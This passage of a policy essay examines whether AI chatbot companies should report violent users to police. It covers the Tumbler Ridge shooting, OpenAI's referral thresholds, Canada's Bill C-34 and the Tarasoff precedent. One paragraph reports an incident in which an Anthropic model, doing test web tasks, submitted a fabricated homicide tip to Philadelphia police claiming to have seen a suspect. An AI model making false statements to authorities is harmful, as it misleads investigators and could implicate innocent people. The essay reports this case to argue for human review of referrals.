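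A useful review would also check each stage separately, because the remedies differ. The software did flag the account in June 2025, so better software would not have helped then, but a better way of spotting returning users might have. The review should also cover near misses, such as an attack that a relative stopped after the company had dismissed the flag, and whether anyone else knew of the plans. On 14 October US authorities charged a man from Washington State with conspiring with Van Rootselaar to plan the attack, according to the Al Jazeera article. If the charge is true, there might have been a second person for police to find in 2025, depending on when the planning began.

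OpenAI has agreed to some of this. Diab reports that in March 2026 Altman assured Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company would re-examine past cases under its new criteria to see whether it should report any of them. The results would show how many accounts resembled Van Rootselaar's, a figure O'Leary's letter did not include.

### Safeguards for people wrongly flagged

If a company reports someone by mistake, he cannot correct the error unless he learns of the report. But telling a reported user immediately could be dangerous if he is about to attack someone or destroy evidence. A sensible compromise is for the company to tell him after a fixed period, say 90 days, unless the police give a reason to wait longer.

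Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, is stricter for social media. When a platform tells a user what it has done about a flagged post, it "must not notify a user of any report" to the police, according to the text published by the Parliament of Canada. The prohibition has no end date. The part of the bill on chatbots neither forbids nor requires such notice.

OpenAI lets banned users appeal. If it has referred a user to the police and decides on appeal that he was, for example, writing a screenplay, it should send a correction to every agency that received the report. Otherwise his name may stay in a police database, where another officer could treat it as a reason for suspicion. The company should also check referrals by group, because software that misreads a dialect will cause more of its harmless speakers to be referred.

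Deciding how long to keep the chats is harder. Deleting them quickly protects people the software wrongly flagged, but Van Rootselaar attacked nearly eight months after her ban, and a company that deleted everything after 90 days could not have learned from the case. Bill C-34 would require social media platforms that remove content inciting violence to keep it for one year, then destroy it unless a legal order requires them to keep it longer. The bill's chatbot provisions contain no such limit. A company could apply the one-year rule to accounts it bans over violence, and delete flags much sooner if reviewers dismiss them.

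The wording of a referral affects how officers respond. Calling someone "a credible threat" makes police more likely to send a tactical team. A better report might read: "The user wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend and that he owns a rifle. We have not verified either statement. Police found evidence of preparation in 12 of our last 200 similar reports." An officer who reads this can see that the risk is serious but that the man is probably not preparing an attack, and can check his record and speak to the woman first. A company that does not know its success rate should say so in the report.

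The report should also include the chatbot's replies, which OpenAI left out in the Brazilian case, according to the man's lawyer. A user's answer to a chatbot's leading question can look very different from a threat he brought up himself.

An incident in Philadelphia shows why a person should check anything that a company's software sends to the police. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on the city's website for unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had instructions not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but none against submitting forms.

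The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

The tip was not a report about a user, so it doesn't show how accurate Anthropic's referrals are. But it was fluent and plausible, and nobody at Anthropic noticed it for ten weeks. If companies let software file reports by itself, officers could receive many like it. Companies should send referrals only through a dedicated channel, under the name of an employee who has read the conversation and can answer questions.

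### Lawsuits and a duty to report

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province accuses the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). It wants money for the costs of the attack, including a new school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its main allegation is that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold at the time.

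Victims and their families have brought 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OpenAI has responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argue that such cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A court could therefore end the California cases without deciding whether OpenAI should have called the police.

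If the cases go ahead, they could produce valuable evidence, because the plaintiffs can ask how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed in 2025 and what it did about them.

The prosecutors behind the December letters want companies to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. They object that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others, and that many platforms ignore clear warning signs. Including crisis teams is sensible, since two of the three cases they cite were suicides.

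Diab opposes a strict legal duty to report. He argues that an AI company has much less information than doctors, who must report suspected child abuse, or banks, which must report suspicious transactions. The company sees fragments of language, while a proper threat assessment also covers the person's history and access to weapons. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot "reliably" tell a hypothetical conversation from one that is likely to lead to harm.

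Diab also expects companies to report too much in order to avoid liability, and the threshold rule shows how strong that incentive could be. Suppose the right threshold for a police visit is 5%, but the company counts only a tenth of the harm to people it wrongly reports, because they rarely sue. Its own threshold falls to 0.5%. Without a duty to report, the company could just as easily make the opposite error. If it counts only a tenth of the benefit of stopping an attack, its threshold rises to about a third. The risk of over-reporting therefore supports a carefully drafted duty as much as it supports having no duty.

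Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks that Canada could pass a reporting law, but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026)). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that reporting is a last resort and would distract from safer design.

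One proposed compromise is an independent body of threat-assessment professionals that would receive the companies' reports and decide which to pass on. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to an agency that works this way. Diab replies that the body would still depend on companies scanning private conversations and would still see only fragments. He is right about the scanning, but a law could let the body check police and firearms records, which would give it much of the context he finds missing.

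Civil-liberties lawyers object mainly to compulsory scanning. Jenin Younes told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far", though she found it hard to dismiss the worry that AI could help someone commit a mass killing. Her objection is weaker against OpenAI and Anthropic, which already scan, than against a law that would make every small company do the same.

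American law has imposed a comparable duty on therapists for fifty years. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the case of the patient who killed a woman after she returned from holiday, the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist had told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go, but nobody warned the woman.

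The *Tarasoff* court did not require perfect predictions, and it allowed different responses, such as warning the victim or calling the police. Both features would suit chatbot companies. But a therapist has met the patient, and the profession has standards for judging what a competent therapist would have noticed. Reviewers of chat logs have no comparable standards yet. A therapist's patients are also a far smaller and riskier group than a chatbot's users. Justice William Clark's dissent warned that patients would confide less and that therapists would overestimate danger. Diab raises the same objections to a duty for AI companies.

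The case is most useful as a model when a user names a target. Warning the target doesn't require arresting the user, and the target may know things that no reviewer can see, as the Florida woman with the threatening screenshots did.

Canada's government has so far decided against a reporting duty. Under Bill C-34, when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The company would have to disclose any criteria it has for notifying the police, how many notifications it made, and which agencies received them. The new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

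Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, supports leaving out a duty to report, which he thinks would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance. He warned earlier that year that finding dangerous users "would almost inevitably require" analysis of private exchanges (Geist). The bill does not entirely avoid this problem, because a chatbot can interrupt a user who expresses violent intent only if software checks the user's messages. Still, software that changes the chatbot's reply intrudes much less than an employee who reads the chat.

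The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear obligations and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. This could happen, but the bill's current text would not let the regulator fine a company merely for failing to report someone. Clear guidelines on which cases companies can safely leave unreported could also reduce over-reporting.

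The bill could still change. By 5 December the parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left, and it will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Geist compares the bill's chatbot duties with two US laws, California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions. Those laws require companies to direct users in crisis to help, but not to report violent users to the police.

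After five years, reviewers of the Canadian law would recommend whether to add a duty to report. The bill requires companies to count their notifications but not to find out how many concerned a real danger. Regulations under the bill could add that requirement. Otherwise the reviewers would have to make their recommendation without knowing how often the notifications were right.
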